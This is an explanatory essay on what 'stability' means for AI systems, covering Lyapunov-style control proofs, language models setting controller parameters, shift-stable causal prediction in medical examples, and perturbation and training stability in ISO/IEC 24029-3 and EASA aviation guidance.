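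Both approaches described so far need equations for the machine. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) shows how to do without them when the machine is linear.

Suppose that x[t+1] = ax[t] + bu[t], and nobody knows a or b. In an experiment the state starts at 1. With an input of 0 it moves to 1.2, and then with an input of 1 it moves to 1.94. Left alone, this machine would run away. Because it is linear, any weighted sum of recorded steps is also a step the machine could take. Take 3.4 times the first step and subtract twice the second:

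- the starting state is 3.4 × 1 − 2 × 1.2 = 1;
- the input is 3.4 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2;
- the next state is 3.4 × 1.2 − 2 × 1.94 = 0.2.

So an input of −2 takes the state from 1 to 0.2. With the controller u = −2x, the state is multiplied by 0.2 at every step, which makes the loop stable. The engineer proved this without working out that a is 1.2 and b is 0.5.

With several state variables, De Persis and Tesi search for weights that make the combined steps satisfy Lyapunov's condition. The search becomes a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves efficiently. The inputs in the experiment must vary enough to show how the machine responds in every direction, which takes at least (m + 1)n + m steps for n state variables and m inputs. Their example is an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, so it needs at least 14 steps. They used 15 steps with random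 inputs and obtained a controller that stabilises the reactor.

Data this rich fit only one linear system if there is no noise, but noisy data fit many, and the controller has to stabilise all of them. Suppose an unmeasured push of up to 0.05 acted on the machine at each step of the small experiment. The weights were 3.4 and −2, so the pushes could have shifted the result by at most 0.05 × (3.4 + 2) = 0.27. The true factor is therefore between −0.07 and 0.47, and every system consistent with the data is stable under this controller. If the pushes could have reached 0.15, the factor might be as high as 1.01, which is unstable, so the proof fails. The engineer would need a different controller, a longer experiment or a machine with smaller disturbances.

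Later work extended the approach to much larger systems than those in the table above. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) covers networks of nonlinear subsystems with up to 2,000 state variables in total. Its method finds a Lyapunov function for each subsystem from data, then combines these functions, provided that effects do not amplify as they travel around the network. The method works only for systems that split into small parts.

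The data cannot establish that the machine is linear. Recordings of a car at moderate speed might fit a linear model almost perfectly and yield a controller with a valid stability proof. But the proof doesn't cover the car near the limit of its tyres' grip, where its behaviour is no longer linear.

### Treating the learned part's error as a disturbance

The remaining approach treats the network as a black box and needs only a bound on its error. Input-to-state stability of the control loop then guarantees that a bounded error keeps the state's deviation from equilibrium bounded.

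Let x be the height of a drone above or below its set point, in metres. A network estimates x from camera images with an error e, and at each step the controller corrects a tenth of the estimated height. Then

x[t+1] = x[t] − 0.1(x[t] + e[t]) = 0.9x[t] + d[t], with d[t] = −0.1e[t].

If the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre, |d| never exceeds 0.1. A drone within 1 metre of the set point then stays within it, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. From further away,

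|x[t]| ≤ 0.9ᵗ|x[0]| + (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

A drone that starts 5 metres off is within 2.4 metres after 10 steps and within 1.02 metres after 50, and the bound approaches 1 metre. The calculation uses only the 1-metre limit, so the result is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

Suppose the developers trained the network over summer fields and the drone flies over snow. This dataset shift raises the largest error from 1 metre to 3. The loop still has a bound, but it is now 3 metres, so it no longer rules out a collision when the drone is hovering 2 metres below a bridge. The proof gives the operator no way to detect that its assumption has failed.

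Worse, the shift can remove the correction entirely. Snow may look the same from every height, so that the network always reports a height of zero. Its error is then −x, which makes d equal to 0.1x, and the equation becomes x[t+1] = x[t]. A steady downdraught of 2 centimetres per step would push the drone down 2 metres in 100 steps, and it would keep sinking. No fixed limit on d holds here, because the error grows with the state. The loop could tolerate such an error only if |d| stayed below 0.1|x| by some margin.

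Some learning methods, such as Gaussian processes, estimate their own error by giving a range of likely values with each prediction. Schoellig and colleagues note that these ranges depend on assumptions about the noise and the kind of function to be learned. They warn that a related method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if it starts from the wrong set of functions. Such assumptions are likely to fail on snow.

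### Language models as a disturbance

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, extend this treatment to language models. In the arrangement they recommend, a fast conventional controller runs the machine, and every few seconds or minutes a language model sets the controller's parameters θ, such as a target or a limit. They write

θ = θ\* + δ,

where θ\* is the ideal choice and δ is the model's error. If the controller's command changes by at most L times any change in θ, the error acts on the machine as a disturbance of size at most L|δ|. If the fast loop is input-to-state stable, the state ends within a bound that grows with |δ|. Other faults also have counterparts in control theory. The time the model takes to answer acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old parameters.

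Suppose the language model in the drone example chooses the target height θ, so that x[t+1] = 0.9x[t] + 0.1θ. The drone settles at whatever height the model chooses. If the right height is 50 metres, the loop is just as stable when the model chooses 500 as when it chooses 52. An engineer can limit the error to 10 metres by making the controller accept only heights from 40 to 60 metres. It is harder to get a bound small enough to be useful.

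Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem". It assumes only that large errors are improbable, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet establish even that for language models in general, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. Small error probabilities also accumulate over repeated calls. If each call has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the error limit, and the controller calls the model every 10 seconds, the chance of at least one excessive error in an hour (360 calls) is about 97%. Lyapunov's definition covers all later time, so a probabilistic guarantee for each call is much weaker.

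Changing a controller's parameters can make the control loop unstable even if each choice of parameters is stable on its own. Suppose a machine has two controllers. Controller A takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (0, 2x₁), and controller B takes it to (2x₂, 0). Either controller alone brings any state to zero within two steps. But if a supervisor alternates between them, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), and the state grows fourfold every two steps. Keeping each controller for at least two steps prevents this growth, so the slowness of language models helps here. Du and Chan list stability under such switching among the questions researchers have largely left unanalysed.

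Du and Chan also find that guarantees get weaker as the language model controls the machine more directly. LLM4PLC uses a language model to write code for industrial controllers, and engineers can verify the code before it runs. RT-2 outputs robot actions directly and has essentially no formal guarantee. They find almost no Lyapunov-style proofs for language models inside control loops.

### How much of AI this covers

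These methods seem to apply only to systems with a plant model (equations for the machine under control) and a set point (the state the machine should hold). Most uses of AI have neither, including radiologists' image classifiers, chatbots and credit-scoring models.

The classical definition doesn't always require a fixed set point or known equations. Harapanahalli and colleagues let the target move, so it can be a planned flight path. De Persis and Tesi use measurements instead of equations, although they have to assume that the machine is linear. A proof still requires a measurable state, a sensible way to measure the distance between states, and some reliable knowledge of how the machine responds. Chatbots don't meet the last requirement, because nobody has a usable description of how users respond to them.

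Control theorists can reply that the systems they cover include many of the most dangerous ones, such as aircraft, cars, power grids, chemical reactors and some medical devices. Instability in these systems can kill people, and the quantities to keep within limits are physical ones like height, voltage and temperature. This is a convincing reason to use the classical definition wherever a control loop exists, but the definition doesn't suit AI in general and adds nothing to a safety case for a classifier.

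Even for these machines, a certificate establishes a property only of the model, as *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) makes explicit. Someone still has to supply the maximum size of any disturbance or mismatch between the model and the real system. Engineers can often measure this for wind or friction. For a car that steers by camera, the equations of motion are well known, but no equation describes how a street at dusk turns into pixels. The size of the disturbance then depends on how wrong the perception network can be in places and weather that its training data did not include, which a Lyapunov function cannot determine.

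## Stability as predictions that hold across environments

A model trained on records of hospitalised pneumonia patients to predict who would die learned to predict a lower risk for those with asthma. Asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The developers intended the model for triage, the decision about whom to admit. It would have rated asthmatics as low-risk before they had received the care that lowered their death rate.

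Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, take this case from earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They argue that deployed predictors often fail this way because the world differs from the training data. They therefore call a predictive distribution shift-stable if it stays the same in every environment considered. Shift stability is meant to address the unfamiliar conditions that a Lyapunov function does not cover.

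Some invented figures show how the admission policy affects the prediction. Suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatic patients on an ordinary ward and 6% in intensive care. For other patients the figures are 10% and 4%. The hospital sends 90% of asthmatics to intensive care but only 10% of the others. Then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4% of asthmatics die, against 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4% of the others, and asthma looks protective. A second hospital has the same four death rates but sends 10% of both groups to intensive care, so 18.6% of its asthmatics die, against 9.4% of the others.

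### Unstable edges and stable distributions

A causal graph has an arrow, called an edge, from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the pneumonia case, one edge runs from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to death. Two environments can share a graph but differ in how some of the causes act, and an edge is unstable if its influence may vary between environments. The edge from asthma to intensive care is unstable because admission policy varies.

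Let Y be the outcome and Z the information the model uses. Subbaswamy and colleagues call P(Y|Z) a stable distribution if

P₁(Y|Z) = P₂(Y|Z)

for any two environments 1 and 2 that share the same causal graph.

Their main theorem shows how to check this from the graph. P(Y|Z) is stable if the mechanism that generates Y is stable and no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge. A path is a sequence of connected edges, whichever way the arrows point, and it is active if it carries a statistical association given the model's inputs. Knowing a common cause or a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path, while knowing a common effect opens it. For example, burglars and cats may be unrelated, but both can set off an alarm, and once it has gone off, ruling out a cat makes a burglar more likely.

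If the model's inputs don't include whether a patient went to intensive care, the path from asthma through intensive care to death is active, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding that input blocks the path and lets the model use the four fixed death rates. A triage nurse could then ask for the risk on an ordinary ward, which is 20% for asthmatics and 10% for others. The pneumonia data did not record intensive care, so the model could not be fixed this way.

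The theorem does not apply if the mechanism that generates Y changes, as it does when a disease becomes more common for reasons outside the graph. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover the earlier example of target shift, in which plants had different rates of faulty pumps.

### Three ways to remove an unstable edge

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Each hospital department has its own equipment and habits, which affect the style of the image, such as its orientation and any printed text. If some departments see more pneumonia than others, the style helps predict the diagnosis. Nobody recorded the department, and each department's habits may change.

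Conditioning means choosing which recorded variables the model uses, and in this example it removes far too much information. The style affects the X-ray, so using either one activates the unstable path. The only stable choice is to ignore both, and the model then gives every patient the same probability, the overall rate of pneumonia.

Intervening is more precise. It means estimating how probable pneumonia would be if someone had set the style regardless of the department's habits. With Y for pneumonia, X for the style and Z for the X-ray, this probability is P(Y|Z, do(X)), where "do" deletes every edge into X. This removes the unstable edge, and the model can still use the X-ray.

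Deleting every edge into a variable can also remove too much. Suppose a blood reading is linked to a disease in two ways. A gene affects both the reading and the disease, in the same way everywhere, and doctors treat the disease with a drug that lowers the reading, in doses that vary by hospital. Intervening on the reading would delete both links. A counterfactual calculation estimates what the reading would have been without the drug, so it removes the drug's effect and keeps the gene's. If each dose lowers the reading by 2, a patient with a reading of 4 after three doses would have had a reading of 10 without the drug. A similar patient at a hospital that gives one dose would have a reading of 8, which also corrects to 10.

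Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that intervening can express every stable distribution that conditioning can, and that counterfactuals can express every one that intervening can. A developer who finds no stable set of features may therefore still find a stable interventional or counterfactual distribution. These distributions require stronger assumptions, however. Training data always suffice to estimate a conditional distribution, but not always an interventional or counterfactual one. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations, such as that each dose has the same effect on everyone.

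All of this depends on a correct graph, which developers often lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest learning the graph from data. This usually only narrows the choice to a family of graphs that fit the data equally well, so they also suggest checking how much the answer varies within the family.

### Bike rentals and the price of stability

Their experiment on real data shows how serious this problem can be. The dataset has two years of hourly records, 17,379 in all, of bike rentals and four weather measurements (temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed). The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals. The seasons served as environments, with each in turn supplying the training data and the other three serving as targets.

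Earlier work by Subbaswamy proposed a graph for these data, but the predictor based on it performed erratically. The researchers suspected that the mechanism behind the rentals itself varies, which would break the theorem's condition on Y. They dropped the graph and used an algorithm that searches for features whose relationship with the outcome looks the same in every environment. The algorithm selected humidity and wind speed, but with a different statistical test it always kept all four features. The search also used data from every season, including the target seasons, which would not be possible in a new environment.

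| Mean squared error | All four features (unstable) | Humidity and wind speed (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Median, source season | 37 | 41 |
| Average, target seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range, target seasons | 105 | 35 |

The unstable model did better than the stable one in the training environment and, on average, in the target seasons. But its errors in the target seasons varied three times as much, and the worst were very large. A rental company can tolerate an occasional bad forecast, so it should probably use the unstable model, with all four features. A hospital may prefer the stable model, despite its higher average error, if it avoids the worst failures.

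Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a single unstable edge, where they varied how far new environments were likely to differ from the training environment. The unstable predictor did better on average than the stable one in the roughly two-thirds of settings with smaller likely differences, but its worst case was worse in every setting. They also tried a compromise that starts from the stable predictor and adds unstable features back as long as doing so lowers the expected error. The compromise had the same bad worst case as the unstable predictor unless the likely differences were large.

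Shift stability gives up some accuracy to protect against large errors when the environment changes. For linear models with normally distributed variables, a stable predictor has exactly the same mean squared error in every environment because it ignores associations that would have improved its predictions in most of them.

### Testing a sepsis model for shifts in medical practice

A reviewer usually receives a finished model and data from one hospital. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) developed a test for this situation in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters, 2.1% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation and trained two models on the rest.

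The classical model was trained in the ordinary way, so its predictions could rely on the fact that doctors order more tests for patients who look ill. The robust model was trained on reweighted data. If doctors tested 80% of a group of sepsis patients, each tested patient in the group counted 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each untested patient counted 1/0.2 = 5 times. This gave tested and untested patients equal total weight within every group, so being tested no longer predicted sepsis. The reweighting approximates an intervention on test ordering.

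The evaluation then searched for the test-ordering pattern under which each model did worst. It selected a given share of the held-out patients, those with the highest expected error, while keeping the mix of age, sex and sepsis the same as in the full sample, so that only the test-ordering pattern could change. A smaller share allowed that pattern to move further from the original.

The estimates could be checked against a second hospital, which had similar patients but ordered a certain blood test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The worst 39% of patients at the first hospital also had a testing rate of 23%, and the classical model's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is good evidence for the method, although both hospitals belong to the same network.

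The robust model had better worst-case accuracy than the classical model, and its lead grew as the share shrank. The difference was statistically significant for shares of 10% or less. The classical model was already fairly stable under milder shifts, and a doubling of the testing rate lowered its accuracy only slightly. The classical model also beat qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, on all of the classical model's own worst-case subsamples.

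Accuracy is a poor measure here, however. A program that always answers "no sepsis" is right for 97.9% of patients. Because the method holds the sepsis rate fixed, the program is also right for 97.9% of every worst-case subsample. It would therefore be rated perfectly stable even though it misses every case of sepsis. The method works with other measures of error, and a safety case would need one that penalises missed sepsis heavily.

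A worst case can also describe a hospital that could not exist. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which the worst 20% subsample has every healthy patient tested and no sick ones. Their method instead lets the developer limit how far the log-odds of being tested may shift. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], so the rise from 11% to 23% is a shift of about 0.9. A reviewer who has seen differences of that size between hospitals might allow shifts of up to 1. Neither method can detect a failure that depends on events missing from the data. For example, emergency department records cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

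### Why causal features often lose

If causal relationships are the stable ones, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should stay accurate in new environments. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, including sepsis and hospital mortality. They used existing research to identify the features that influence each outcome. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the training domain and outside it. The models with every feature also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain.

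Nastl and Hardt don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Later work has largely explained which assumption fails. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, trace the problem to causes that nobody recorded. In their main example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where C₁ is an unrecorded cause, C₂ is a recorded one, and X is a proxy, such as a laboratory value that reflects an unmeasured bodily state. The causes and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. A model that uses only C₂ has a mean squared error of 2. Adding X lets the model estimate C₁, which lowers the error to 1.5.

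Now suppose the environment changes and neither model is retrained. If the laboratory's measurements of X become noisier by a variance of 4, the error of the model that uses X rises to 2.5, and the causal model has the lower error. But if C₁ is 2 units higher on average, the causal model's error rises to 6, while the error of the model that uses X rises only to 2.5. The causal model uses only a true cause, but it still isn't shift-stable, because P(Y|C₂) depends on C₁, which is not among its inputs.

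Zuo and Wang propose deciding in each new environment whether to use the proxy. Unlabelled data are often enough to make this decision, because a noisier laboratory increases the variance of X. Their method beat fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the application to census incomes. It cannot work when a harmful shift and a harmless one change the inputs in the same way.

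Results also depend on the choice of test data. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets on which causal models had most clearly underperformed. Many of the features labelled causal had shifted a great deal between domains, and many of the other features had hardly shifted. In a simulation where the non-causal relationships changed sign, the causal model performed better. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues more broadly that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make misleading correlations harmful. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the overall average on such benchmarks had hidden coherent groups of examples for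 which better accuracy on familiar data did not bring better accuracy on new data.

For safety assurance, a list of causal features is therefore not evidence that a model will stay stable under distribution shift unless it comes with an argument that no important cause is missing. A good average across new domains is also weak evidence, because a model can still be wrong about one group of patients, as the pneumonia model would have been.

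### Images and large models

Nobody can draw a useful causal graph of a million pixels, but researchers can describe images by a few attributes, such as background and camera type, and consider shifts in those. Thams and colleagues evaluate an image classifier this way. The approach requires someone to first think of the attribute that matters.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to find the stable features using training data from several environments, so developers do not need to supply a graph. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every environment. Suppose that 90% of the cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and 70% in another. The best weight to give to grass then differs between the sets, so IRM should discard the grass and keep the animal's shape.

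In practice the gains have been small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared IRM with ordinary training on handwritten digits with misleading colours. With 500 training examples, IRM reached 72% accuracy on shifted data and ordinary training reached 69%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91% and 90%. Colour is an easy case because it is a simple signal that shifts strongly. Subtle shifts spread over many dimensions are harder to remove. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), report a comparison in which IRM reached 65.5% accuracy on shifted data, against 80.9% for an ordinary neural network. They attribute the gap to shifts in hidden common causes of the inputs and the outcome.

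Large pretrained models are trained on data from far more environments than any of these, but they still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on questions where misleading correlations cause errors, and the best model scored 37.9%. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models, which score the answers of other models, had partly learned to judge tasks involving images by the text alone. This worked on familiar data and failed elsewhere. Training designed to counter the shortcut raised average accuracy over six shifted test scenarios from 68.1% to 78.5%. That gain is much larger than IRM's on the coloured digits, and it came from targeting a shortcut the researchers had already identified.

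Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM, which he helped invent, was superior. He suggests that language models may offer a better way to test for invariance, because their answers can include reasoning. He proposes that the model list perspectives that might change its answer, answer from each one, and keep what the answers have in common, or abstain if they share nothing. For example, it might assess a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. He has not yet tested the procedure, and he points out that it cannot catch errors repeated throughout the training corpus. If every source gives the wrong dose of a drug, all three simulated specialists will give it too.

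Lopez-Paz names scale as the main counterargument. On this view, enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model would need no special method for invariance. He replies that new environments keep appearing. The pneumonia example supports him, since more records from the same hospital would only have reinforced what the model had learned about asthma. Records from hospitals with other admission policies would have helped, but someone would have to know that admission policy matters to look for them. Neither IRM nor a larger dataset determines which environments a safety case must cover.

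### A definition without time

Shift stability compares two environments without considering state, trajectory or the order of events, so an overnight change of admission policy and a drift over ten years count as the same shift. A control engineer would call this robustness, and Ullrich and colleagues use that name for a nearly identical equality. Subbaswamy and colleagues call it both stability and robustness in their work on sepsis.

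An operator cannot rely on shift stability to limit the effect of a disturbance, as a Lyapunov proof would. If a patient's blood pressure swings from minute to minute, the predicted risk may swing just as much, and the model is still shift-stable as long as a copy of it at another hospital would give the same risk for the same readings.

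## Stability in technical standards: unchanged outputs and repeatable training

Standards bodies are now writing tests in which a system is stable if its output does not change when a tester alters the input in a specified way, a property called perturbation stability. A model whose predicted risk swings with every small change in a patient's blood pressure would fail these tests, though it could still be shift-stable.

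The case for defining stability as unchanged outputs is practical. An assessor usually receives a finished model, often with neither a trusted causal graph nor the equations needed for a Lyapunov proof. But anyone who can run the model can alter its inputs, count how often the output changes, and compare the count with a pass mark. The test works for images, text and sensor readings, and the assessor can repeat it after every update.

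ISO/IEC 24029-3 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), a draft standard on statistical tests for the robustness of neural networks, builds on this idea. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under any circumstances, and stability is one of several properties that contribute to it. Developers must set their thresholds before the test and justify them in writing. They must also collect new data once the system is in use and check it against the same thresholds.

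The document was apparently still a draft in late 2026. ISO lists it as under development. Voting on it closed on 28 April, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*.

### Stability, sensitivity and reachability

ISO defines stability as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". If f is the system and P is the set of alterations under test, this means

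f(p(x)) = f(x) for every alteration p in P.

The alterations might be typing errors, sensor noise or rotations of an image.

Strict invariance is the wrong test for a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, because a little noise in the image will always change the estimate slightly. For such cases ISO has a separate property, sensitivity, which allows the output to change within a limit. The name is confusing, since a system meets the requirement by not reacting too much. One example in the draft is a test that adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that the system's confidence that the text is positive doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

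Reachability is whether an agent controlled by the network can get into a given set of states, such as a drone hitting the ground. The tester treats every input as independent when testing stability and sensitivity, but has to examine connected sequences of inputs for reachability because each action affects what the network receives next.

This difference matters when errors add up. Suppose a warehouse robot tracks its position by summing estimated movements, and each estimate is 1 centimetre too long. The robot passes a sensitivity test with a tolerance of 2 centimetres at every step, but after 1,000 steps its estimated position is off by 10 metres.

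Reachability is therefore the closest of the three to what control engineers mean by stability, although ISO uses the word "stability" for a property that doesn't involve time. It is also the hardest to test by sampling. A controller that chooses among three commands can produce about 3.5 billion different sequences in 20 steps, and a million simulated runs would cover at most 0.03% of them. ISO warns that testers can miss sequences that lead to the dangerous states, and that even the probability of having missed one is hard to assess. It recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the output space is small enough and the tester runs enough sequences to cover it properly.

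### A typing-error test from start to finish

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. ISO suggests swapping neighbouring characters to test stability against typing errors. With invented figures, the test might run like this:

1. The clinic describes the domain (messages from its own patients) and the perturbation (one swap of two neighbouring characters per message).
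2. It sets a threshold in advance: fewer than 2% of answers may change. The draft contains no such figure. The clinic has to derive one from the task, the context and good practice.
3. Testers collect 1,000 representative messages and run each one twice, as written and with a random swap.
4. The answer changes for 13 messages, a failure rate of 1.3%.
5. Since 1.3% is below 2%, the model counts as robust to this perturbation.

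The test is easy to run because nobody has to know which messages are really urgent, but a message that the model wrongly marks as routine both times counts as a pass.

The pass also depends partly on luck. This kind of ISO test compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, without a margin for sampling error. A model whose true failure rate was 2.5% would still pass about 13% of the time with 1,000 messages. The clinic could reduce this risk by testing more messages or setting the pass mark for the sample well below the rate it can tolerate.

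ISO also describes an approach that compares performance on normal and altered data. It requires correct labels, and it can hide unstable outputs. If, out of 1,000 answers, noise makes 40 right ones wrong and 20 wrong ones right, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, even though at least 60 outputs have changed.

### What a pass leaves open

A program that marks every message as routine passes the typing-error test with no failures. Defenders of the test can fairly reply that ISO defines robustness as maintaining performance, so an assessor would also measure performance and reject the program.

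More invariance is not always better, even for a good model. ISO mentions rotation invariance as something a tester might check in an image system, but a digit reader that ignores every rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9.

The typing-error test has the same problem in a less obvious form. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring characters can turn any text into any rearrangement of its characters. If no single swap changed the model's answer on any text, every rearrangement would get the same answer, and the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A model that takes word order into account must therefore change its answer at some swap, so a failure rate of zero over all possible texts is undesirable. Deciding which changes should affect the answer requires knowledge of the task.

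Passing a test on sampled inputs also does not prove that any particular input outside the sample would pass. A message of 200 characters has 199 neighbouring pairs, and the clinic's test tried one of them. Even 3,000 random trials with no failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for inputs that arise in the same way as the sample.

Random tests are especially weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker. A classifier might compute a weighted sum of the million numbers in an image and compare it with a cut-off. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum, but noise of the same total size that an attacker matches to the weights typically shifts the sum about 1,000 times as much, a ratio of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The classifier could therefore pass a random-noise test by a wide margin and still fail against an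 attack that no viewer would notice. ISO counts resistance to such attacks as part of robustness and describes separate tests for it.

ISO states that statistical methods "are not sound", meaning that a pass is not a guarantee. Their advantage is that they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. Formal methods, covered in an earlier part of the same standard, can give guarantees, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers them limited so far to local evaluations, which cover the area around individual inputs.

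### Two objectives in aviation

EASA uses the word stability for two different things in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies that want approval for a learned component. Two of them, both in section C.3.1.6 on verifying the learning process, concern stability:

- Objective LM-11 asks for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms".
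- Objective LM-12 asks the applicant to verify and document the stability of the trained model across its whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work.

Suppose a network locates the runway in camera images. For LM-12, testers leave the network unchanged and disturb its inputs, for example with sensor noise. These tests of perturbation stability must cover ordinary cases as well as edge and corner cases. A separate objective, LM-13, covers robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks.

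For LM-11, the developers change the training, for example by replacing some images, adding labelling errors or starting from different random weights, and then check how much the resulting network changes. EASA wants this analysis partly to show that the learning process is repeatable.

A system can meet one objective and fail the other. For example, a training procedure could flip a coin and return either a network that always answers "land" or one that always answers "go around". Each network is perfectly stable against noise, but the training procedure is as unstable as it could be.

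The applicant, rather than EASA, defines the acceptable levels for both and documents them under objective LM-02 (section C.3.1.4). EASA adds that the perturbations in stability tests should be representative of the operational design domain, so noise much weaker than the camera will be exposed to in flight wouldn't be enough.

The two bodies' vocabularies overlap partly by design. The slides of EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) show that the agency's research project on approving machine learning set out to align its concepts with ISO/IEC 24029. In the same slides, Numalis, a company that was one of the project's partners, described itself as an editor of ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness. ISO also uses "stability" in the training sense when it recommends retraining a model with one example left out at a time, to assess "the stability of the model across individual data points".

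### Algorithmic stability

Only one trained network goes into the aircraft, but an assessor can still learn something about it from the stability of the training procedure. If leaving out any one training example would hardly change the network, it can't have simply memorised its examples, and its error on them should be a fair estimate of its error on new ones.

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff turned this idea into a theorem in 2002. Let S be a training set of m examples, A(S) the model that a learning algorithm produces from it, and S∖i the same set without example i. Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the model's error on an example z. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

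|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every i and every z. Leaving out one example must never change the error on any example by more than β.

If errors lie between 0 and M, and all examples come independently from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M)√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

A model trained with a stable algorithm is unlikely to do much worse on new data than it did in training. This guarantee is useful when β falls quickly as the training set grows.

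Suppose the algorithm predicts the average of m numbers between 0 and 1, and the error is the distance from the prediction to the true number. Leaving out one number moves the average by at most 1/m, so β = 1/m. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.08.

For large networks the theorem usually guarantees nothing, because many of them can fit any labels, even random ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2016 with ordinary image networks and 50,000 pictures. Suppose such a network is trained without one picture and then predicts a label for it. If the picture is put back with a different label and the network is trained again, the new network fits that label. Measured against that label, the first network's error on the picture is 1 and the new network's is 0. Since β has to cover the worst case,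 it is 1, and the theorem's limit on the true error is at least 2, which rules nothing out because an error rate can never exceed 1.

Later proofs tightened the formula, but they don't help when β is as large as the largest possible error. Researchers have also studied versions that average over realistic data instead of taking the worst case. These avoid the argument above, but they require assumptions about the data that an assessor would have to check. Directly measuring the effect of leaving out each example would take 50,000 extra training runs for a set of 50,000 pictures.

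EASA has met the same difficulty with another family of bounds. Objective LM-04 asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse a model may do in operation than in development. One formula in the EASA paper uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With n training examples, the gap stays below

√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

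with probability at least 1 − δ. If d is a million, which is modest for a neural network, a million examples give a limit of 0.83. Getting it down to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

It suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime. If a finished model is tested on 10,000 examples that played no part in training, its true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured rate, with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. This estimate is probably more useful to an assessor than a bound from algorithmic stability, but it too fails if the aircraft encounters data from a different distribution.

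### From guidance to European rules

EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules, for which Issue 2 of the Concept Paper was meant to serve as a basis. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present.

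The two stability objectives may continue under another name. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". The suggested questions don't mention stability, but the same paper uses "algorithm and model robustness" for research that covered both objectives. Applicants also have to find their own methods for much of this work. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for objectives tied to concepts such as the operational design domain.

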